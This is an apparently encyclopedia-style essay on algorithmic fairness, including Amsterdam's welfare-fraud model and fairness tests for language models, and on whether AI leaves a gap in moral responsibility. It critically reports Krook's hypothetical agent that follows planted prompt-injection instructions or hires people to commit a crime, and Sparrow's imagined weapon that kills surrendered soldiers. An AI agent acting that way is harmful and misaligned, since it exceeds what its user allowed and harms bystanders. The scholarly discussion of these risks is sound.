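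His last reason is political. In 2016 Amazon used data to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said it was considering only cost and efficiency. Journalists found that the share of black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of white residents. Narayanan thinks Amazon's approach was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities, but he asks how much of a country's past injustice a delivery company must make up for. Researchers can write a criterion to fit almost any answer. He thinks the public should choose the criterion through democratic politics, and that it will resist any it finds unacceptable, however well philosophers defend it. But the public can have the authority to choose and still choose badly, so this reason concerns who should set the standard and doesn't settle whether an algorithm can violate it.

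Narayanan's own examples suggest a reply. Facebook changed how it delivers ads, Amazon scrapped a CV screener biased against women, and a British police force changed a custody tool after complaints that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He counts these changes as achievements, though he thinks they are few and happened only under public or legal pressure. He and his co-authors had also called unequal error rates a useful diagnostic, which is close to Fleisher's view that the criteria are evidence.

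"Category error" therefore seems too strong. If algorithms were not the kind of thing that can be unfair, nothing we learned about the CV screener could have supported calling it unfair. We can call an exam unfair because one question assumes that pupils have been skiing, even though the exam's effect on their lives depends on what schools do with the marks. Narayanan's cases do support the weaker claim that an algorithm with equal statistics across groups can be used by an unjust institution, and that changing the algorithm may be the least useful remedy.

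### Complaints that need no comparison

Some complaints about algorithms are non-comparative, meaning that they don't depend on how other people are treated. An applicant who objects to performing for a machine, for example, has the same complaint even if everyone else must do it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses four other complaints of this kind: that a system is inaccurate, that it judges people by group statistics, that no human makes the decision, and that nobody explains the result. Some philosophers use "fairness" only for comparative complaints and call the others matters of justice. American constitutional law similarly distinguishes equal protection from due process.

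If several people named Jamila happen to default in a bank's training data, its model might give every Jamila a lower score. Creel and Hellman argue that this arbitrariness is not a moral problem in itself. It may become one if all lenders use the same model, or train different models on the same data, because a Jamila who would repay then cannot borrow anywhere. Her main complaint is then that she has lost an important opportunity. Her complaint against a single bank is weaker, because no lender can promise to be right about everyone. The bank may owe her reasonable care, and a court that can jail her owes her more.

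The complaint about group statistics is harder to state, because almost any prediction about a person relies on what similar people have done. Eidelson argues that decision-makers may use statistics about race or sex if they also attend to how a person's own choices set her apart. Schauer holds that equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences. If Eidelson is right, the complaint is that the bank fails to respect an applicant as someone who makes choices, and she could still make it if the bank judged everybody by group statistics.

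Eggert (2025) gives two reasons why it may matter that a human decides. Machines are not bound by moral duties, and they lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. A defendant might complain that nobody grasped what prison would mean for him. This seems to be a demand for recognition, and using the same machine to judge every defendant would not meet it. But a clerk who applies a points table without thinking has this ability and does not use it, so if defendants have a claim to someone's actual attention, a human signature on the machine's decision is not enough. Call-centre applicants also have a comparative complaint when software assesses them but the employer interviews engineers in person.

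The demand for an explanation comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by fairness. We call a trial unfair if the accused cannot see the evidence, even if the same rule applies to every defendant. An explanation may help someone find and correct an error. Vredenburgh bases the right to one more broadly on "informed self-advocacy", which requires people to know beforehand how an institution will decide, so that they can plan, and afterwards how it decided, so that they can object. Others think institutions owe people explanations as a form of respect. Human minds are opaque too, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems should have to explain themselves better than people do. A judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones, but a higher court can at least reject them.

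### Whether race and sex can be isolated

Comparative complaints also depend on facts about the wider society. Beigang proposes checking whether a bank treats black and white applicants alike by comparing people who are similar in everything except race. Suppose the bank refuses a black applicant and accepts a white one with a higher income. We might say that the two aren't comparable because their incomes differ, or that a lower income is part of what being black amounts to in that society, in which case the bank has responded to race.

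Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, favour the second answer. On their view race and sex are socially constructed, meaning that social practices help to make these categories what they are. Suppose a model learns that mathematics graduates make successful programmers, and its training data do not record anyone's sex. Schools and families steer men towards mathematics and women away from it. If being a man consists partly in being treated this way, the model is still using sex.

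If they are right, it is a mistake to treat race as a label that we can vary while everything else stays the same. The strong conclusion is that we can learn nothing about fairness between real groups from statistics based on such labels. A more modest one is that anyone who uses the statistics must defend the view of race or sex they depend on.

Weinberger replies that we can still study discrimination as cause and effect if we focus on signals of race or sex. For example, a researcher can send employers identical CVs under different names and compare the replies, without deciding what race is. This keeps a large body of experiments valid, but it helps less with the programmer model, which receives no name or other obvious signal. Changing the name would not affect the model's score, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that the test had missed how sex entered the score. However, they still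 need to explain when it is wrong to use a trait correlated with sex, since such a trait, like a mathematics degree, may also show that someone can program.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits broke, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and avoid bias.

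City staff trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular inputs, and used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following figures for the first version of the model. "Wrongly flagged" means the model flagged an application that did not merit investigation.

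| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. This is a weaker requirement than equal false positive rates. The table implies that about 53 per cent of Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of non-Dutch applicants did not merit investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 28 per cent of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation and 37 per cent of the non-Dutch ones.

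By the city's measure, the first version was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city found roughly the opposite pattern when it ran the same test on its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

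Staff then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had merited investigation, they gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the rest. Among those who had not merited it, they did the reverse. When they tested the new version on earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the last row of the table had grown. It also found that a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants, had grown.

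In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It told residents, in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, however, the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better at identifying those who warranted investigation. The official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

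The excess of investigations probably arose because the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. A higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the model had screened 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That would match the reported gap between the sexes, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that auditors who compare single figures will raise false alarms about small groups, and proposes testing whether gaps could be due to chance.

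Better statistics would not have satisfied everyone. The city had consulted its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, which persuaded staff to drop age and other inputs but still asked the city in March 2022 to end the project. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate and affected citizens' fundamental rights. That objection would apply even if every row of the table were equal. A right of appeal might not have won recipients over either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that benefit recipients reject AI in welfare decisions and that being able to appeal raises their trust only slightly.

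The council's objection supports Narayanan, but checking the model for bias also taught the city about the institution, because staff learned that their caseworkers were biased too. After the pilot, the city went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept because nobody had corrected the old process's biases.

### Models with no single task

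Smart Check had one task, and investigators could check whether its flags were right, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed task and often no right answer to check against. Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that the usual definitions of fairness either do not apply to such a model or are impossible to put into practice. For example, we need a yes-or-no output, a true answer and a known population to calculate a false positive rate, and a draft email has none of these.

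Developers also cannot leave race or sex out of a language model's training data as easily as a lender deletes a column from a table, because the text is full of references to people's origins and sex. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she had grown up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil and could speak the language. Removing information about sex might suit lending but would make medical advice worse. Checking each part of a system separately does not guarantee fairness either, because two fair models can form an unfair system when one feeds its output to the other.

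Anthis and colleagues' argument is a strong reason to distrust a general claim that some language model is fair. They did not develop it mathematically, so their "impossibility" is not a theorem like Kleinberg and colleagues' result. If a bank asks the model which applicants will repay and rejects everyone above a certain risk, the bank has a task, a threshold and outcomes, so it can still calculate error rates for its own applicants as before. Anthis and colleagues also recommend evaluating models in particular contexts.

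Many existing fairness tests change the group mentioned in a question and check that the answer stays the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. But the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. American law may require a shop that bans headwear to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap, and a synagogue may consider religion when hiring a director.

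Wang and colleagues wrote eight tests with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions a model should distinguish between two groups, and in the other half it should not. They calculated two scores:

- Difference awareness: of the questions that call for a distinction, the share in which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness: the number of those correct answers, divided by that number plus the number of times the model draws a distinction where it should not.

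If a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where it should distinguish between groups, and wrongly distinguishes in 200 of 1,000 where it should not, it scores 60 per cent on difference awareness and 600 out of 800, or 75 per cent, on contextual awareness. A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness.

Of ten models tested in late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b did best on popular fairness tests, scoring at least 95 per cent, but they seldom scored above 75 per cent on the new tests. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias usually lowered its difference awareness. For example, its output might change from a correct statement that women were overrepresented in an occupation to a denial. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but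 the flaw in the earlier tests does not depend on which models are tested.

Four of the eight tests concern facts, such as the law or the make-up of an occupation. The other four build in contested values, for example about affirmative action or who may wear a war bonnet to a costume party. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the tests whose values they accept and not to average the scores. A high score on a value-based test shows that a model follows a particular conception of fairness, but that conception still needs to be justified.

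A model may also apply a conception of fairness that nobody chose. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and 150 people answered when asked to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one example, the items are worth $236 to the pirate, who receives a trophy and a jacket together worth $73. His share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total to him, but the division is envy-free only if no pirate would prefer another's share to his own.

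The people and the models both approved of envy-free divisions most often, but people also accepted divisions that met only weaker standards about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, gave the same answer as the matched person 61 per cent of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4-14B did so 67 per cent of the time. When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model made it in over 80 per cent of cases, while people did so in fewer than half. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

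The wording of the question also affected the standard applied. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, the models they examined tended to reason about proportionality or envy. When asked whether they wanted to swap, the models mostly reasoned about their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. People accepted their share 73 per cent of the time but declined to swap 31 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, accepting its share 25 per cent of the time and declining to swap 46 per cent of the time.

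Han and colleagues tested shares for individuals and left out need, merit and past disadvantage, so their results do not show how models would divide resources between social groups. But the results do matter when a model negotiates for someone. When items cannot be split, an envy-free division often does not exist, and a model that accepts only envy-free divisions may turn down a share its user would have taken. Training two models on the human answers did not solve this. One improved on some questions by copying the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on questions about swaps.

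## Responsibility and the argument that AI leaves a gap

If a model negotiating for a user turns down a share she would have taken, she may want to know who is responsible for her loss, and may not care which standard of fairness the model applied. "Responsible" has several senses, which are easiest to tell apart in the case of an accident.

Suppose a supermarket delivers groceries with small wheeled robots that adjust their routes as they gain experience. One has learned to save time by cutting across a car park exit. It knocks down a pedestrian, Ruth, who breaks her wrist.

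The robot and the parked van that hid Ruth from its camera are both causally responsible for the injury, as a falling branch might be. The depot manager is responsible for the robots because of her role, as a lifeguard is responsible for a pool. She would have had that responsibility even if nothing had gone wrong. She is also blameworthy, meaning a fitting target of blame or resentment, if she ignored reports of near misses at the same exit.

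Ruth can ask why the robots use that exit. Whoever owes her the reasons is answerable for the accident, even if the reasons turn out to be good. The supermarket may also be liable, which means it or its insurer must pay for her treatment although nobody did anything wrong. Someone also has a duty to stop the robots from causing another accident, and that duty could fall on a manager who joined the company after this one.

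People who worry that AI leaves a responsibility gap usually worry that no one is to blame when it causes harm. Compensation from an insurer would not close that gap, because the insurer is not to blame for the harm.

### The conditions of blame

Most philosophers think a person is to blame for an outcome only if she meets a control condition and a knowledge condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one common view of control, on which she must have been able to do otherwise.

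The knowledge condition is harder to state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on the wall of a gym and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He loses that excuse if he ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, because he is to blame for not knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls such blame derivative, since we trace it back to something he did earlier.

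Philosophers disagree about how much John must have foreseen. Some think he is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that exactly that kind of event might result. Others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt, and many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A stricter group holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier occasion when the person knowingly did wrong. Such occasions may be rare. If they are, and this group is right, people are to blame much less often than we suppose, with or without AI.

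Both conditions concern the person who acts. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson started instead from the resentment, gratitude and other "reactive attitudes" with which people respond to her. He held that our practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. As Oimann and Tollon explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, this reversed philosophers' earlier assumption that we should hold someone responsible because she is responsible. The obvious objection is that a practice can be mistaken, since toddlers would not become blameworthy if most people began to resent them. Strawson's followers usually answer that a reactive attitude must also be fitting.

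Oimann and Tollon sorted some frequently cited writers on AI by this distinction and found none who both gave priority to our practices and believed in a responsibility gap. Those who see a gap start from capacities such as control and then find nobody who has them. Someone who starts from practices can expect them to adapt to new machines, but she still has to say when resentment is fitting, and the most natural answers again involve control and knowledge.

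### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from capacities. He mostly took it for granted that we cannot blame the machine, and with that premise made explicit his argument is:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Machines that learn do some things that no manufacturer, programmer or operator controls or can foresee.
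3. The machine is not itself a fit target of blame.
4. So no one is to blame for those things.

Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who has control of an ordinary machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator accepts responsibility when she uses the machine as described, and the manufacturer remains responsible for defects. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. No manual can list what a machine will do if the machine keeps changing in response to its surroundings.

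One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they should learn to leave idle cars waiting there, and afterwards they should stop. They learn by trial and error, so even a better programmer could not have removed the errors. Suppose a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, even if it could prove that waiting times would eventually reach their minimum. A person could not supervise 16 lifts in a 90-floor building from moment to moment either. Matthias also considers giving up such machines unrealistic, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

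A loss can be nobody's fault without leaving a responsibility gap. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that seems due and the amount that anyone bears. He draws on three conditions proposed by Johannes Himmelreich: something with at least a minimal capacity to act performed the action, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. A courier who cut across the car park exit without looking would be to blame for Ruth's wrist, so there is a gap if nobody is to blame for what the robot did. The Mars case leaves no gap because it fails the third condition: a careful human driver who lost the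 vehicle in a storm would not be to blame.

### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing its type

The manufacturer can foresee that lifts of this type will sometimes strand someone, even though it cannot foresee that one will strand a particular executive on a particular morning. Matthias considered this in a footnote, where he wrote that a statistical fact, such as 97 per cent of lifts running within 1 per cent of their best performance, does not help to decide who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. But blame does not depend on guarantees. If John needed to foresee only that someone might get hurt, the manufacturer foresaw enough to be blamed.

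This does not mean that the manufacturer is to blame. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, knowing that it would give some healthy patients false alarms, which they considered the lesser evil. If they are blameless, it is because the risk was worth taking, not because they couldn't foresee it. People also ask whether the risk was worth taking when bridges and medicines cause harm. Matthias's argument fully applies only when a machine causes a type of harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

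An AI agent built on a language model can surprise its developer without learning anything while in use, because its behaviour depends on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output and whatever it encounters through other software. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists several ways an agent may depart from what its user asked. It may pursue a goal the user did not intend, invent facts, make an error, or follow instructions that a stranger has planted in its input (prompt injection).

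Krook imagines a user who gives an agent a lawful goal and her credit card details. The agent hires people through an online labour platform and commits a crime, and they may not know they are taking part. One platform already lets agents hire people, though some users call it a scam. In February 2026 an agent used it to request that someone bring its user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona.

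Krook concludes that neither developers nor users can predict what an agent will do. This is convincing for particular acts, but types of act are easier to predict. Each failure on his list already has a name, and developers build safeguards because they expect agents to go wrong. The user may not foresee the crime, but a developer can foresee that planted instructions will sometimes redirect agents with access to money. Krook himself wants the law to hold users liable without proof of intent for risks that are common knowledge, and a risk can be common knowledge only if people can foresee it. He reasons from how agents work rather than from counts of incidents, so he leaves open how often they cause types of harm that nobody expected.

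### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, agreed that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow's argument is about future weapons that would choose their own targets for their own reasons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources.

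He then asks whom we could put on trial. The programmers may have done careful work and warned the army that the weapon might choose wrongly, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer's orders influenced the weapon's choice but did not determine it.

Sparrow thinks that we could blame the machine only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. The suffering must be real enough that we would owe the machine something if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it. He compares the weapons he has in mind to child soldiers, who make enough of their own choices that their commanders do not control them, but who do not understand enough to deserve punishment.

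Matthias concluded that law and morality must find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow drew a stronger conclusion by adding the premise that an army may use a weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes. He considers this the minimum respect we owe an enemy, and thinks that without it we would be treating enemies like vermin. He also thinks the relatives of the dead have a right to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He therefore concludes that using fully autonomous weapons would be wrong. An army could blame the officer anyway, but that would be unfair to him.

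The added premise is plausible for killing in war but much less plausible for lifts, so Sparrow's conclusion does not extend to most uses of AI. The relatives are also partly demanding an explanation. An officer can explain why he sent the weapon, but not why it chose those soldiers. The comparison with child soldiers is also awkward for Sparrow, because many people would put most of the blame on the commander who armed the child, whatever the child chose to do.

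### Many hands

Some outcomes are hard to blame on anyone because too many people contributed to them. Political theorists have called this the problem of many hands since Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980. Da Silva gives the example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy about checks and management, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to impose what seemed a fitting penalty.

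Matthias's gap differs from the problem of many hands in that nobody could have foreseen the outcome. When many hands are involved, each person may have known what she was doing and controlled her own small part, and a complete record of who did what would help us add up the faults. Such a record would not help in Matthias's cases, which can also arise with a single manufacturer and a single user.

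A gap can arise even with only a few people and no machine, as in a case that Da Silva takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A committee of three will cut their firm's pay to fund safety measures only if a majority says yes to each of three questions. Suppose each member says no to a different question. All three then oppose the cut, but every question passes by two votes to one, and the cut goes ahead. If employees feel wronged by it, each member can point to a vote against it.

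AI often combines the problem of many hands with unpredictability. A partly automated car may involve a driver, a manufacturer, a software supplier, a separate firm that trains the models, thousands of other drivers whose data was used, and several public agencies that set standards and license drivers. If the car crashes, investigators may need to find out who contributed and what each could have foreseen.

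### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has focused too much on blame and on machines that learn. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described. For example, a partly automated car might have an avoidable crash that no single person could have predicted or prevented, so everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can rely on such excuses will take less care, and that victims will look for a scapegoat.

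Moral accountability, in their sense, is close to answerability. People ask one another why they did something and expect a reply. A doctor who uses an AI system to make a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for it. Even the system's designers may not know exactly how it distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones.

Public accountability is more formal, since officials must explain themselves to a body that can judge them and impose consequences. When a government automates its decisions, it moves discretion from case workers to programmers and data analysts, whom citizens usually can't meet. Some American states bought software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it made mistakes, the private contractors could not or would not explain them.

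Active responsibility is the forward-looking kind. The manager of a technology company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that protecting people's privacy from those products is not her job. Soldiers with a new weapon may know the law well but lack the training to follow it or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

Da Silva objects that grouping these problems together can cause confusion, because solving one may not solve the others. A patient who gets an explanation of a wrong diagnosis may still have nobody to blame for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the causes differ but think the gaps affect one another, since people who expect to explain themselves tend to be more careful. Both points seem right, but "gap" is a misleading word for the manager's failure, because she is neglecting a duty and may well be to blame.

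### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that a gap must open once AI agents are autonomous enough. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and ask how to divide responsibility for an outcome into shares. They propose four axioms:

- Attributability: anyone who has a share made a causal difference to the outcome.
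- Foreseeability: nobody's share is larger than the probability she could have given the outcome, based on what she knew and what she did.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches a set minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

In the theorem, an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the degree to which its beliefs are independent of hers. The theorem concerns loops of influence that include both people and AI. In one example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose findings go back to the diagnostic program. If the smallest such loop has n members, and every AI agent in such loops has an autonomy above 1 − 1/n, no division of responsibility satisfies all the axioms.

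With three members, the threshold is two-thirds. Suppose the less autonomous of the two programs scores 0.7. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can then give the outcome a probability above 0.3 (1 − 0.7). By the foreseeability axiom, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the three together can bear at most 0.9. Nobody outside the loop made a causal difference, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one and completeness fails. If the score were 0.6, each member could bear up to 0.4, and their shares could add up to 1. The theorem does not apply to groups without such loops. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran their calculations on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which they present as a check that the model is consistent, not as evidence that real systems fit it.

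The autonomy of AI agents need not stop people from foreseeing an outcome, because the outcome can be likely whatever the agents do. A trader may have no idea which shares her programs will buy today and still be 90 per cent sure that the programs will lose money. Tibebu and Shemtaga are therefore wrong to infer that people with little information about what the agents will do cannot give the outcome a high probability. Matthias similarly moved too quickly from unforeseeable acts to unforeseeable types of outcome.

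The axioms also conflict in ordinary accidents that involve no AI. If three workers each see a 10 per cent chance that a scaffold will fall, together they can bear at most 30 per cent of the responsibility. To show that a satisfactory division exists below their threshold, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, but the workers' probabilities add up to only 0.3.

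Even a valid proof would show a gap in moral responsibility only if its axioms were true of moral responsibility, and at least two of them seem false. Suppose a woman points a six-chamber revolver with one bullet in it at a friend and pulls the trigger, foreseeing a one-in-six chance of killing him. If the gun fires, she bears more than a sixth of the responsibility. John, who ignored the warning sign, assigned no probability to Mary's fall, but we can still blame him for it.

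The completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. But two people who plan a murder together can each be fully to blame, and no one is to blame when the Mars vehicle falls into its hole. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom partly by citing joint and several liability, under which a court can make any one of several defendants pay for the whole loss. That rule concerns who must pay, and it suggests that several people can each be fully responsible, rather than that their shares add up to 1.

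Tibebu and Shemtaga also let AI agents bear shares of responsibility. In their medical example, the less autonomous program in the loop scores only 0.175, so they conclude that a legitimate division exists. But under their formula, the doctor can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility, and software must bear the rest. Matthias and Sparrow would say this leaves a gap, since neither thinks we can blame the software. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. Their result therefore depends on a contested view of who can be responsible, as well as on how autonomous the agents are.

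## Answers to the responsibility gap argument

Matthias argued that there is a responsibility gap by assuming that blame requires control and foresight, that people can neither control nor foresee some of what learning machines do, and that we cannot blame the machine instead. Some philosophers dispute these assumptions, and each has been challenged. Others accept that nobody is to blame for some of the harm, but say that people are responsible in another way, or that little is lost if nobody is to blame.

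### Whether careful people leave a gap

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) accepts that gaps may exist but doubts that anyone has said when they occur. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, then sends it out without trying to find or reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is to blame, although she neither foresaw nor controlled what it did. A gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. But people who take proper care with an ordinary machine also escape blame when it hurts someone. Königs thinks believers in the gap have yet to identify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

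Defenders of the argument could answer by pointing to what the machine did. Suppose the supermarket tested its delivery robots for months, limited their speed and reviewed their routes every night. One afternoon a robot learned to cut across the car park exit, and it hit Ruth before anyone had seen the new route. Taking that route would have been careless in a human courier, but no person chose it.

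Königs distrusts this comparison, which comes from Himmelreich, because the result depends on which courier we imagine. A courier who edged past the parked van that hid Ruth while watching for pedestrians might also have hit her, and would not have been to blame. We can narrow the comparison by imagining a courier who saw only what the camera recorded and moved exactly as the robot did. If that courier would have been careless, there is a gap. But such gaps are probably rare, and they tend not to recur. After Ruth's accident, the supermarket knows that its robots take short cuts through traffic, and if it changes nothing, it will be to blame for the next accident.

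Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worried that people who can escape blame will take less care. Königs replies that a responsibility gap excuses only people who already took care. A careless engineer can still justly be blamed, sued and punished. He is right about what people deserve, but victims also have to prove carelessness. If several firms trained and modified a system and kept poor records, it may be impossible to tell a careless engineer from a careful one. That is an old problem of evidence, and better records would reduce it.

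Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a gap at all. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) defends the same conclusion. According to Da Silva, Tigard argues partly that responsibility includes several practices, so people can still demand reasons where blame is out of place. But Da Silva points out that this variety can also weaken Tigard's case. If blaming people and asking them for reasons are separate practices, Ruth may get her reasons and still have nobody to blame.

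### Answering for harm without fault

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* gives the most developed account of what people owe when they are not to blame. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an answer, in which he acknowledges his part, explains what happened from his side and assures them that he took care.

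Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. It is strict because it requires no fault. In law, someone under strict liability has to pay or face punishment even if she can show she took every precaution. Under strict answerability, the lorry driver can escape blame by showing that he took care, but he still owes the parents that explanation.

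The argument for this borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today and can't, the same reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had every reason not to hit a child. Now that he has hit one, the next best thing includes answering to the parents, because refusing would add disrespect to their loss. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as a proof.

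The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. In his view, people answer for what reflects their judgment, and this driver has no judgment to defend or correct. The driver also had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against hitting the child, because he could not have foreseen that she would be there. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that he had an earlier opportunity. When he checked his brakes and drove slowly, he was already responding to the reasons against hitting anyone. But he used that opportunity well, and it is not obvious why he should still have anything to answer for. Our reaction to a driver who shrugs remains better evidence than this reply that the driver is answerable.

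When an AI system causes harm, many people may be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up whenever its sensors detect a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. On a foggy day the car speeds up and skids. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both are answerable even if neither was at fault. An engineer whose faulty backup system never came into play is not answerable, because she contributed nothing to the crash.

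Kiener argues that adding more people does not reduce anyone's answerability, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. A small contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer, or put her further down the list of people to ask, but it doesn't remove the obligation. Testers, interface designers, safety consultants and regulators can all be answerable for the same crash. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This abundance is also a problem, because victims cannot question everybody, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

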